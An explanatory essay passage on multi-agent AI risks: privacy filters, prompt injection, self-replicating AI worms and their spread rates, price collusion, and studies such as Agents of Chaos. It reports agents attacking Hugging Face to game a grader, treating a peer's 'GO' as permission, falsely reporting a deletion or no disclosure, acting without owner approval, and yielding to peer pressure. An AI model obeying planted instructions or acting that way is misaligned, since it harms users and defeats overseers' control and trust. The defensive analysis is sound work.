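Telling an assistant to be discreet helps a little, as MAGPIE showed, but it can also backfire. *AgentSocialBench* (2026) found that agents instructed in how to describe sensitive facts in general terms discussed those facts more. In *GapLeak* (2026), instructions that limited what web agents could read or submit reduced disclosure, but the agents completed fewer tasks.

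A stricter approach is to keep unneeded information away from the assistant. Before the errand starts, a separate model can classify each item as relevant or not, then pass it on whole or block it. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), this yes-or-no filter still let 67.3% of ConVerse's attempts succeed in travel planning with GPT-5. Ruth's calendar is clearly relevant to her booking, so the filter would pass on the job interview along with the free slots.

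Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore built a filter that rewrites records at the level of detail the task needs. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", for example. The filter sits between the user's records and the assistant and never receives the other agent's messages, so the other agent can't manipulate it. A second filter converts each incoming message into a fixed set of fields, such as price and star rating, and discards the rest. When an agent requested prescription details for "medical compatibility checks", the second filter dropped the request because it had no field for it. This filter also removes most injected instructions.

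With both filters, the success rate on the same travel tests fell to 5.5%. That result slightly overstates how well the filters work, because the tests used the two invented travellers whose conversations had supplied the filters' rules, but the filters did nearly as well with two new travellers. Across travel, property and insurance, the filters cut GPT-5's leaks from 84.7% of attempts to 10.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72.9% to 16.8%. The quality of the plans mostly stayed the same or improved. Many of the remaining leaks gave too much detail about a permitted subject, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough.

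Each filter needs an extra call to a model on every turn, so two filters add twenty calls to a ten-turn conversation. Each subject also needs its own rules. A more serious problem is that fixed fields suit only predictable conversations. Ruth's assistant can ask an unusual question, such as whether her sister may sit in, but a filter with no field for the answer will discard the reply. Even generalised facts can identify someone when combined, since few families in one small area share the same rare allergy, budget and holiday dates.

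Processing Ruth's records on her phone would keep them from the company that runs the assistant, and storing the tokens there would force a thief to attack phones one at a time. The clinic would still learn just as much, because the assistant would still have to send it a message. A phone also can't run the largest models. Abdelnabi and colleagues think a small model could do the filtering, although they tested only large ones. If they are right, a phone could filter the records and send only the shortened version to a stronger model elsewhere. I find this more promising than doing everything on the phone.

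The assistant could also ask Ruth before it shares anything. The assistants in *ConVerse* worked without human approval. The request would have to show her the actual message, because an assistant's account of what it shared can be false. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which browser agents had leaked information about their users. In 34.5% of them, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details.

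Ruth also has to read the prompts. If her assistant contacts thirty clinics and asks her each time, she will probably start tapping "Allow" without reading long before the thirtieth. The assistant should instead show her one message, "Sore knee for a month, free Tuesday afternoon or Thursday morning", ask once whether it may go to all thirty, and interrupt her again only if a clinic asks for something else.

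## How do false claims and malicious instructions pass from one AI to another?

Ruth's assistant reads messages, files and notes that other applications have written. Some contain honest mistakes, and a few may contain instructions from someone who wants to misuse the assistant. Either can spread through many applications, because each one that accepts a claim or an instruction may pass it on.

### How a guess becomes a diagnosis

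Suppose the health app tells Ruth's assistant that her step counts are consistent with a cartilage tear, but that many other problems look the same and only an examination can identify the cause. The assistant shortens this to "possible cartilage tear" when it books the appointment. The clinic's agent then enters "cartilage tear" in the form's field for the reason for the visit. Neither application did anything unreasonable, but the shared care record now contains a diagnosis that nobody has made.

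The claim has lost its caveats and its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who passed it on. Someone reading the care record can't tell whether "cartilage tear" came from a scan or a step counter.

Small losses add up over a long chain. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of keeping a claim and its caveats intact, and no step repairs earlier damage, the chance that both survive all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even at 99% per step, it is only about 90%. Ruth's errand has just a few steps, but applications may read and rewrite a care record for years.

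The claim can then seem better supported than it was at first. In the spring, Ruth's assistant asks her health app, her insurer's agent and a fitness app whether she has torn the cartilage. All three read the care record and say yes. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they are all repeating one guess. The health app might find its own guess in the record and treat it as confirmation. Applications could avoid much of this by passing on the original wording with its source and date, and by counting sources instead of replies.

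An agent can also mistake its peers' behaviour for evidence that an action is authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that decided to continue a real attack and cited its peers' actions as justification. Its peers were attacking too, but that didn't show that anyone had authorised the attack.

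*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how much gets lost at each hand-off, using planted claims rather than honest mistakes. In its simulated offices and households, each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants couldn't message one another, but their users asked them to read, write and edit shared files. The researchers planted a claim in one file, with an instruction to remember it and pass it on. Some claims were as harmless as "the user prefers Coca-Cola".

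When an assistant that had adopted the claim wrote a new file, it included the claim 69% of the time and the exact instruction 55% of the time. The next assistant to read an affected file adopted the claim between 69% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Assistants passed on the claim more reliably than the wording around it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants ended up with the claim, but only 71% kept enough of the instruction to spread it further. Assistants may lose caveats in the same way, since caveats are also wording around a claim, but the experiment didn't test this. Honest claims may also spread less because they don't come with an order to repeat them.

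The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes a 2024 attack in which altered agents spread a false claim to their whole group by making up evidence for it.

### When a model obeys what it reads

*Prompt injection* happens when text is placed in material an AI reads, and the AI wrongly treats that text as an instruction. This is possible because a model receives its user's request, its developer's rules and the contents of a web page as one long piece of text. The model has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only information, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

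Gizmodo describes a test by OpenAI in which an automated attacker put a malicious e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail and followed its hidden instruction to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI is optimistic about reducing the risk over time but accepts that it may never eliminate it.

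Links between agents make the problem worse, partly because agents may trust requests from one another too readily. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"), describes demonstrations by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the US federal government and others. One agent picked up a malicious instruction and passed it to the next as an ordinary task. The second agent carried it out because it trusted requests from inside the organisation, although it might have rejected the same request from the attacker.

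Mohiuddin gives this kind of attack its own name, while another researcher, Markus Vervier, regards it as a form of ordinary prompt injection. One of the flaws, in a tool from the security company Rapid7, scored 2.7 out of 10 for severity. Another, in Google's software for connecting agents to databases, scored 8. Both companies have fixed their flaws.

The second agent may also have permissions that the first one lacks. If someone without those permissions gets the agent to use them on their behalf, security engineers call the agent a *confused deputy*.

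### A help-desk ticket with an administrator's powers

ServiceNow makes software that organisations use to run help desks and other internal services. Its AI agents can find one another and share a job that one can't finish alone. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which looks for security weaknesses in business software, showed how someone outside a conversation could exploit this.

Costello created a junior user who could open help-desk tickets but not read anyone else's. This user opened a ticket that contained a hidden instruction for any agent that read it. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket, a routine and harmless job. The agent read the instruction and got help from a more powerful agent that could read and change records. That agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the junior user's ticket, where the user could read them.

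The agents could do this because they worked with the permissions of the administrator who started the job, not those of the person who wrote the instruction. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to send confidential data out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as calling this alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". The company updated its documentation and e-mailed customers about the risk, but according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, it left the feature on by default.

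ServiceNow's position has some merit, because customers buy specialised agents so that they can work together, and an administrator can change the settings. But Costello found that agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and became visible to one another, often without anyone realising, and administrators can't make a real choice about a setting they don't know exists. Costello thinks customers should have to switch the feature on themselves.

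He also recommends that a person approve each powerful action, and that organisations put agents in small teams with only the tools they need for one task. Small teams limit the damage from a planted instruction, though an agent can still obey it. Requiring approval would have stopped the attack if the administrator had read the request carefully, but it removes much of the convenience of having agents.

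All of these agents ran on one company's platform, so a single administrator could at least regroup them, but no single administrator controls all the agents involved in Ruth's errand. If her assistant obeyed an instruction planted on the clinic's website and asked her insurer to send future refunds to a new bank account, the insurer's agent would receive an authenticated request from Ruth's own assistant.

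### Instructions that copy themselves

An instruction can do far more harm if each agent that obeys it also passes it on. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a *reproduction number*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. The same calculation works for instructions:

reproduction number = contacts per day × chance of acceptance × days before removal

Suppose an infected agent contacts 20 others a day for three days before someone stops it, and each has a 5% chance of accepting the instruction. The reproduction number is 20 × 0.05 × 3 = 3. One case leads to three, then nine, then 27, and the tenth round would add about 59,000 new cases if there were enough agents to infect. If the chance is 1%, the reproduction number is 20 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.6. A hundred infected agents then infect 60 others, who infect 36, and the outbreak dies out after a total of about 250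 cases.

The instruction keeps spreading only while the reproduction number is above 1, and a defender can lower it by changing any of the three factors. In the first example, removing the instruction after half a day would work as well as making the agents six times harder to fool, since either gives 0.5. Growth also slows by itself as fewer uninfected agents remain. With a reproduction number of 3, each case causes only one more when two thirds of the agents are already infected.

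In 2024, researchers demonstrated malicious instructions that spread from one AI to another. *Morris II*, by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, spread among e-mail assistants that stored incoming messages and looked them up when writing new ones. *Agent Smith* used a doctored image instead of text, and spread through the memories and conversations of simulated agents that could see pictures. *Prompt Infection* tracked an instruction through simulated groups of 30 to 50 agents. The instruction spread almost exponentially before levelling off, and reached every agent within the first quarter of the simulation. It soon disappeared unless it also made agents rate it as important enough to recall from memory.

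These settings were simplified, but in *AgentWorm* (first titled *ClawWorm*), Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, on a closed network. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the malicious instruction in a file that it reads whenever it starts, carried out a harmful action after restarting, and then passed the instruction on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40% for agents running on Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for those on Minimax-M2.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the attack succeeded 54% of the time on the first attempt and 78% of the time within three attempts.

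The attack lasted much longer when agents passed on exact copies than when they reworded it. When agents had to repeat the instruction in their own words, it weakened at each step, from a coordinator's order to a colleague's suggestion, and lasted an average of three hand-offs out of a possible five. When they recommended a malicious *skill*, one of the add-on packages that OpenClaw users share, every agent received an exact copy and the attack lasted an average of 4.8 hand-offs. Exact copying protects an attack from distortion, just as it would protect the health app's caveats.

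Zhang and colleagues assumed that an infected agent would meet five others in each round of contacts. They multiplied this number by the success rates and got 2.0 to 4.2 new cases per round. They projected that even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents every round, between 37% and 58% of agents would still be infected at any time. These projections are for a hypothetical network; real agents may meet fewer others, and people who share a chat with them might notice a strange request and step in. But the agents themselves never removed the instruction in any of 90 tests, each with five restarts.

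The attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spread through ordinary files that people passed between their assistants, so the agents didn't need to contact one another. In larger simulations with 30 assistants, three infected files spread the attack to 60–80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Assistants infected early on each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average.

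Infected assistants varied widely around this average, with 53% infecting no others and the most infectious 20% causing 69% of the spread. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 of the simulation's time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory is therefore not enough, because the next infected file can put the instruction back.

The attack depended on infected assistants sending their files to a service run by the attacker, which repaired any damage to the instruction. An assistant that could send files only to approved addresses would not have spread this version. Newer models also made the attack more expensive. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find an instruction that spread with GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then, the instruction was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time.

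### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

People have tried to plant instructions for agents they don't own. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of them at its peak, according to *Mind Viruses* (2026). A risk assessment cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus* found 506 posts there, within 72 hours, that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. The count doesn't measure how many agents followed the instructions.

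A self-copying instruction has also worked in a widely used product. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions from human readers in a document. When someone used that document as a source for a new one, Microsoft's Copilot for Word followed the instructions and copied them into the new file, which could then infect others. Microsoft confirmed the problem in March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published his findings but kept the wording of the instructions secret.

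*GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its models before release. On 25 September 2026, the company disclosed that this system had produced instructions that made agents copy them into their own e-mails and files, although OpenAI had not set out to create such instructions. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations and plans to train future models not to reproduce such text.

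None of these cases was an outbreak among ordinary users' assistants. The Copilot demonstration shows that an outbreak could start in a widely used product, but not how far it would spread. It could spread quickly if a company's staff reuse the same few templates every week, but would probably spread less if they rarely use one another's documents as sources.

### What protection costs

The simplest defence is to warn agents about suspicious messages. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested how such warnings affect cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction that would lead to an explosion if the others went along with it. Separately, they asked agents to do unusual but harmless things.

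They compared a written safety instruction with what they called a *vaccine*, a false memory in which the agent had already received a different malicious request and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refused, and an active version, in which it also warned the other agents. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
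|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The written instructions prevented nearly half of the explosions but also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The effect was most extreme with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, which never caused an explosion with the active instruction but accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. An assistant this wary might refuse the clinic's request that Ruth bring her old running shoes.

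The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation, so security measures don't always make agents less cooperative. The evidence for them is limited, though. The experiment used one imaginary laboratory, 12 fairly simple attacks and models from 2024, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

Zhang and colleagues tested the kind of warnings that OpenClaw users write for their own agents. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and detailed rules against changing the agent's settings reduced it to 37%. Blocking dangerous commands prevented the harmful action but hardly affected the spread of the malicious instruction, which agents still stored and passed on.

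Only a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area that discards an agent's changes when the session ends, stopped the attack completely. But it also discards useful changes the agent makes to its own settings. OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but Zhang and colleagues found it switched on in none of the 14 active set-ups and 36 backups whose settings people had published. People find it hard to keep using protections that interrupt them. One user who had turned on a different protection, which asks for approval before running commands, reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on it and then weakened it.

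Another option is to check what an assistant writes in its memory. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a classifier that looked for stored instructions that seemed to come from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack, but also flagged four of 24 harmless ones. If Ruth's assistant used it, she might occasionally have to repeat that she prefers morning appointments. That seems a minor inconvenience, provided the classifier works as well against attackers who know about it.

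### Keeping data apart from instructions

Warnings and classifiers still rely on a model to recognise a bad instruction. Some newer designs try to keep outside text away from the part of the system that makes decisions. Google has introduced a User Alignment Critic, a second model that checks the agent's plans against what the user wants. According to Gizmodo, this model receives no third-party content, so an instruction on a web page can't reach it directly.

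Suppose a message from the clinic contains a planted instruction, and Ruth's assistant decides to send her symptom diary to an unknown address. A checker of this kind would compare that plan with her request for a physiotherapy appointment, and it could refuse. But it would need a second model to review each plan, and it might block an unusual step that Ruth would have approved. The message filter that Abdelnabi and colleagues built to protect privacy separates data from instructions more strictly, but it discards useful answers that don't fit its fixed fields.

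OpenAI assumes that someone will eventually fool an agent, so it recommends limiting what the agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The employer knows that some customers will lie, so it sets rules and limits instead of expecting the worker to spot every lie. Ruth could similarly let her assistant book appointments but not change her bank details. She rarely changes those details, so the limit would be only a small inconvenience.

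Separating data from instructions is harder when one AI consults another, because advice often recommends an action. Ruth's assistant can't ignore every recommendation without ignoring its advisers. An attacker could even have written the note "avoid physiotherapy" in her care record to send her to a different clinic, and a checker that sees only her request and her assistant's plan couldn't tell. The assistant would have to find out who wrote the note and what they based it on, and the care record may no longer contain either.

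## How can exchanges between AIs go wrong when no one attacks them?

Ruth has an appointment on Thursday, and somebody has to collect her daughter from nursery at noon. Ruth's AI assistant sees that her husband is free and leaves the job to him. Her husband's assistant sees that Ruth's appointment ends before eleven and leaves it to her. Nobody collects the girl, although both assistants read the calendars correctly and nobody lied to them or planted an instruction.

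Hammond and colleagues call this *miscoordination*, a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal. In *conflict*, agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Suppose Ruth and another patient would both gain by swapping appointments, and their assistants bargain over who should pay £15 for the swap. If both assistants hold out for better terms until the deadline passes, the patients keep slots they didn't want. *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want, such as between competing sellers. Two clinics' agents might both keep the price of a session at £70, even though either clinic could profitably charge £50, because each agent has learned that the other will match any cut.

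Better communication would have got Ruth's daughter home. It would have helped the two patients less, because their assistants already understood each other well. It could also make it easier for the clinics to collude.

### How a book about flies came to cost $23 million

Some failures come from a *feedback loop*, in which each program responds to what the other has just done. In 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the prices of the two new copies until he could explain them.

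Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later, the second seller's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen thinks the first seller wanted to be very slightly cheaper. The second seller probably didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiply the price in every round:

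0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The price therefore rose by about 27% a day. At that rate, a book that starts at $134.97 passes $23 million after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. The more expensive copy cost $3,536,675.57 one day and peaked at $23,698,655.93 eight rounds later, on 18 April. Somebody evidently noticed, because the next day the first seller's price dropped to $106.23. The second seller's program then cut its price to $134.97, still 27% higher than the first seller's.

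Prices in such a loop rise if the product of the two factors is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. If two clinics' programs each undercut the other by 2%, the price falls by about 4% a round and halves in about 17 rounds. A maximum price in either bookseller's program would have stopped the rise, but neither had one.

Many agents can also form a loop by reacting to the same price, without exchanging messages. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through scenarios of this kind, including one in which trading agents on an electricity grid all move together. Suppose assistants in 10,000 homes each charge a car at 7 kilowatts in the cheapest hour of the night. If they all pick 2 a.m., demand jumps by 70 megawatts and that hour becomes expensive. The next night they all pick 3 a.m. and cause the same problem. Each household's plan is reasonable given the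 previous night's prices. This case is imagined, unlike the book price that reached $23 million, but it requires only thousands of copies of the same sensible rule.

### High prices without an agreement

The booksellers' programs were not colluding, because neither seller gained from a price that nobody would pay. Colluding sellers keep prices at a level where customers still buy and the sellers earn more than they would by competing.

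Two agents can arrive at such prices without any agreement. Suppose two clinics share 20 patients a week, and a session costs £30 to provide. If both charge £70, each treats ten patients and earns £400. One clinic then cuts its price to £68, attracts all 20 patients and earns £760 that week, £360 more than before. If the other clinic matches the cut a week later, each earns £380 a week. The first clinic now earns £20 a week less than it did at the old price, but it would take 18 weeks to lose the £360 it gained, so it had a reason to cut its price.

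Now suppose the other clinic's agent checks prices constantly and matches the cut within an hour. If the clinics are open 40 hours a week, the first gains only about £9 before its price is matched, and the lower price wipes out that gain within three days. An agent that tracks its profits could learn that cutting prices loses money. Both agents would then charge £70 indefinitely, and an investigator who read all their messages would find no agreement on prices.

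In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested language models in a similar position by having agents set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The agents kept prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, apparently in part to avoid starting a price war. Small differences in the wording of their instructions, which a shop owner might have thought harmless, affected how high the prices went.

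The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real shops. Its market had few sellers and invented customers, and the models it used are now old. Thirty clinics would find it harder than two to keep prices high together, because a single clinic short of patients could undercut the rest. An assistant that can ask all thirty makes that price cut worth more to the clinic, since more patients will hear of it. The risk seems greatest where a few sellers use fast pricing agents and buyers can't easily go elsewhere.

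### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock for two weeks and let people interact with them however they liked, whereas most experiments with agents last minutes and follow a script. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, a virtual machine with its own storage, an e-mail account and access to the chat service Discord, where it could talk to people and to some of the other agents. Each agent could run any command on its machine, install software and rewrite its own instructions.

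Shapira and colleagues encouraged twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents. The study aimed to find what could go wrong rather than how often, so its eleven case studies don't give a failure rate.

In the longest exchange, a tester who wanted to create an endless conversation told two agents, Ash and Flux, to act as relays. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to reply with its thoughts and another question. The instruction gave neither agent a reason to stop, and they were still replying to each other at least nine days later. By then they had designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux had set up regular checks for new messages on an open-ended schedule. The exchange came to about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 words, so it cost little.

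A false alarm inspired this test. Ash and Flux seemed to be stuck in a loop, and Flux's owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents to write more every few messages. Anyone who reads a striking conversation between agents should first check whether a person was keeping it going.

Another attempt produced a failure the tester hadn't planned. When the tester asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code in public to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but didn't intervene, and Flux sorted it out after about six minutes. In a different test, Ash started two background programs that would run indefinitely. It could list the problems that more such programs would cause, but left these two running. A language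 model would probably recognise that no book about flies is worth $23 million, but these cases suggest that it might still do nothing about the price.

The table shows how far people and agents each contributed to six of the episodes.

| Episode | What a person did | What the agents added |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-day exchange | Told two agents to keep replying | A joint project and a permanent check for messages |
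| Flux's supposed twin | Asked for a comparison of notes | The confusion and the published code |
| Attempt to shut down other agents | Planted the order in a document that Ash consulted | Ash gave another agent the document without prompting |
| False accusation e-mailed to Ash's contacts | Posed as Ash's owner and ordered it | Little, as Ash followed the order |
| Rejection of a false story about a stolen account | Sent the story to two agents | Each agent treated the other's agreement as support |
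| Warning about a suspicious researcher | Reminded two agents to check their e-mail | The warning and a stricter shared policy |

Most of the other failures involved one agent and one determined tester. For example, a researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then pressed Ash to delete the e-mail containing it. Ash couldn't delete single e-mails, so it reset its whole mail program, with the researcher's approval but not its owner's. In another case, an agent gave a stranger a list of 124 e-mails. These problems are serious, but they would exist even if AIs never contacted one another.

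Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but its owner could still see the e-mail in the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues point out that such a report creates a false record that later decisions may depend on. If the applications had been linked and a second agent had asked Ash whether the secret was gone, it would have got a confident, wrong answer, though Ash did not intend to mislead.

The last two rows of the table involve the same pair of agents, Doug and Mira, and show how contact between agents can help. A researcher had asked each of them to move a file. Mira agreed and Doug refused. When they read each other's summaries of the day, Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira adopted Doug's caution. Mira learned from the warning that another agent had received the same request.

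In the case of the supposedly stolen account, the agents had no such extra information. A researcher e-mailed both of them, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. They checked by messaging the Discord account, and the person using it replied that all was well. Each agent's agreement then reassured the other, although both relied on that one reply. They correctly concluded that the account had not been stolen, but the check would also have passed if it had been, because an impostor would have given the same reply.

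### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that was stuck left a request for help where other agents could read it, and they began to answer.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct what followed. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

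Most of the agents on the message board seem to have had tasks they couldn't do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the marking program would also check how they got each answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked.

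OpenAI's version of the marking program made no such check, so hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. They did so because they shared a mistaken belief and kept repeating it to one another.

The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and its recipients passed parts of these on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Other agents looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. The result was not always efficient. One agent's traffic held up another's work, and the second agent complained that the first had ignored requests to pause.

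This best fits Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion, although the agents weren't competitors. The people in charge had wanted them to work separately, but they cooperated.

In their recorded reasoning, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to join. One described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

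OpenAI thinks agents picked up the habit of contacting other agents from training in which they were meant to collaborate. That training is useful, since an assistant that can't work with a clinic's agent can't help Ruth. But it is hard to teach an agent to cooperate with the clinic's agent while ignoring assignments from agents it doesn't know.

The test did real damage, since the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. But it doesn't show how ordinary assistants behave. The agents worked without many of the usual safeguards, and about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Even that might not be enough for a very large network.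 If the rate of such behavior fell from one agent in 100 under test conditions to one in 10,000 in ordinary use, a hundred agents in a network of a million would still do something like this.

Wijk and colleagues had good access, but they spent only six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of this material. Those agents made mistakes, sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents took part.

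### Did the agents influence one another?

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Peer pressure may explain this, but nearly all of them ran on the same model and had the same goal, so many might have done the same if each had found the opportunity alone. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to put the same agent in the same situation many times and change only its peers' behaviour.

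In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Viljami Laurmaa describes placing an AI agent in an imaginary finance team, with a rule against opening a certain folder. Laurmaa is an engineer at Check Point, a security company that sells software for controlling AI agents, so his employer has an interest in the result. The agent had to write a report that required a file from that folder, so it could obey the rule only by saying that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates, which Laurmaa had written in advance.

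At first, the teammates said they would obey the rule. In some runs, several of them later reported that they had changed their minds and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

| Teammates who changed their minds | Runs in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Four | 74% |
| Eight | 98% |

In a separate series of runs, open persuasion instead made the agent break the rule less often. The agent broke it 33% of the time without pressure, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and 17% when one asked the agent to return a favour. In an earlier version of the test, however, a single teammate's change of mind raised the rate to 48%.

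Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind among colleagues looks like new information, while an argument is easier to recognise as pressure. If eight careful colleagues suddenly open a forbidden folder, an agent may conclude that the rule has changed. A person might conclude the same, and at work would often be right. The reasoning goes wrong when the colleagues know no more than the agent and are also taking cues from one another. The same weakness makes models give up correct answers when a group contradicts them, but here it leads to a forbidden action.

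In a real team, one violation could lead to others. As a rough illustration, if ten agents all behaved like the one Laurmaa tested, about four would open the folder at the start. The other six would see this, and at a rate of 74%, about four of them would follow. The last two would then have seen eight colleagues break the rule, and would almost certainly break it too. This probably overstates the effect, because the agents that held out at first may be harder to sway than average. But Laurmaa found that messages from agents that had really broken the rule were as influential as his scripted ones.

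The results don't fully match the Hugging Face incident, in which an agent treated another's "GO" as permission. Laurmaa's agent became more cautious when teammates told it that the rule no longer applied. The models, training and instructions all differed. Laurmaa doesn't name the model he used, and he tested only one scenario, which he had adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. An agent that almost always obeyed the rule to begin with might be much harder to sway.

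He also found that in more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of mind, the agent never gave a teammate as its reason. About 90% of the time it gave no reason. If Ruth's assistant broke one of her rules because other patients' assistants had done something similar, it might not mention them when explaining why. To investigate the failure, she would need a record of what the assistant had read before it acted.

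### What agents do outside tests

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, is the clearest case of agents from many owners meeting in public. *Mind Viruses* counted tens of thousands of agents there, but Shapira and colleagues say 2.6 million registered in its first weeks. The two figures may count different things, because anyone can register an agent that then does little.

Neither figure shows how much of the activity people directed, and a post looks the same whether an owner dictated it, suggested the subject or had nothing to do with it. After Ash had reset its mail program, for example, its owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published an account on Moltbook, and it was Ash's own idea to present the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests even from people in authority. On another occasion, Ash published the names of six researchers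 without their consent, and Shapira and colleagues say it did so autonomously. A person posing as Ash's owner ordered it to publish the false accusation, which would also have appeared on Moltbook if the site hadn't suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason.

The six agents generally showed little initiative. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners told them to work independently. Faults in the scheduling software caused some of this, but the habit continued after an update fixed part of the problem. The fact that thousands of agents talked on Moltbook therefore doesn't show that they had something to say.

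This leaves fairly little evidence from ordinary use. The booksellers' loop happened in a real market, but the programs were far simpler than a language model. Ash and the other five agents used real e-mail and a real social network, but researchers were trying to make them fail. The attack on Hugging Face, a real company, began in a test. So far, the evidence that language models collude on prices comes from experiments with invented sellers, and the evidence on how teammates who change their minds affect a model comes from experiments with scripted colleagues.

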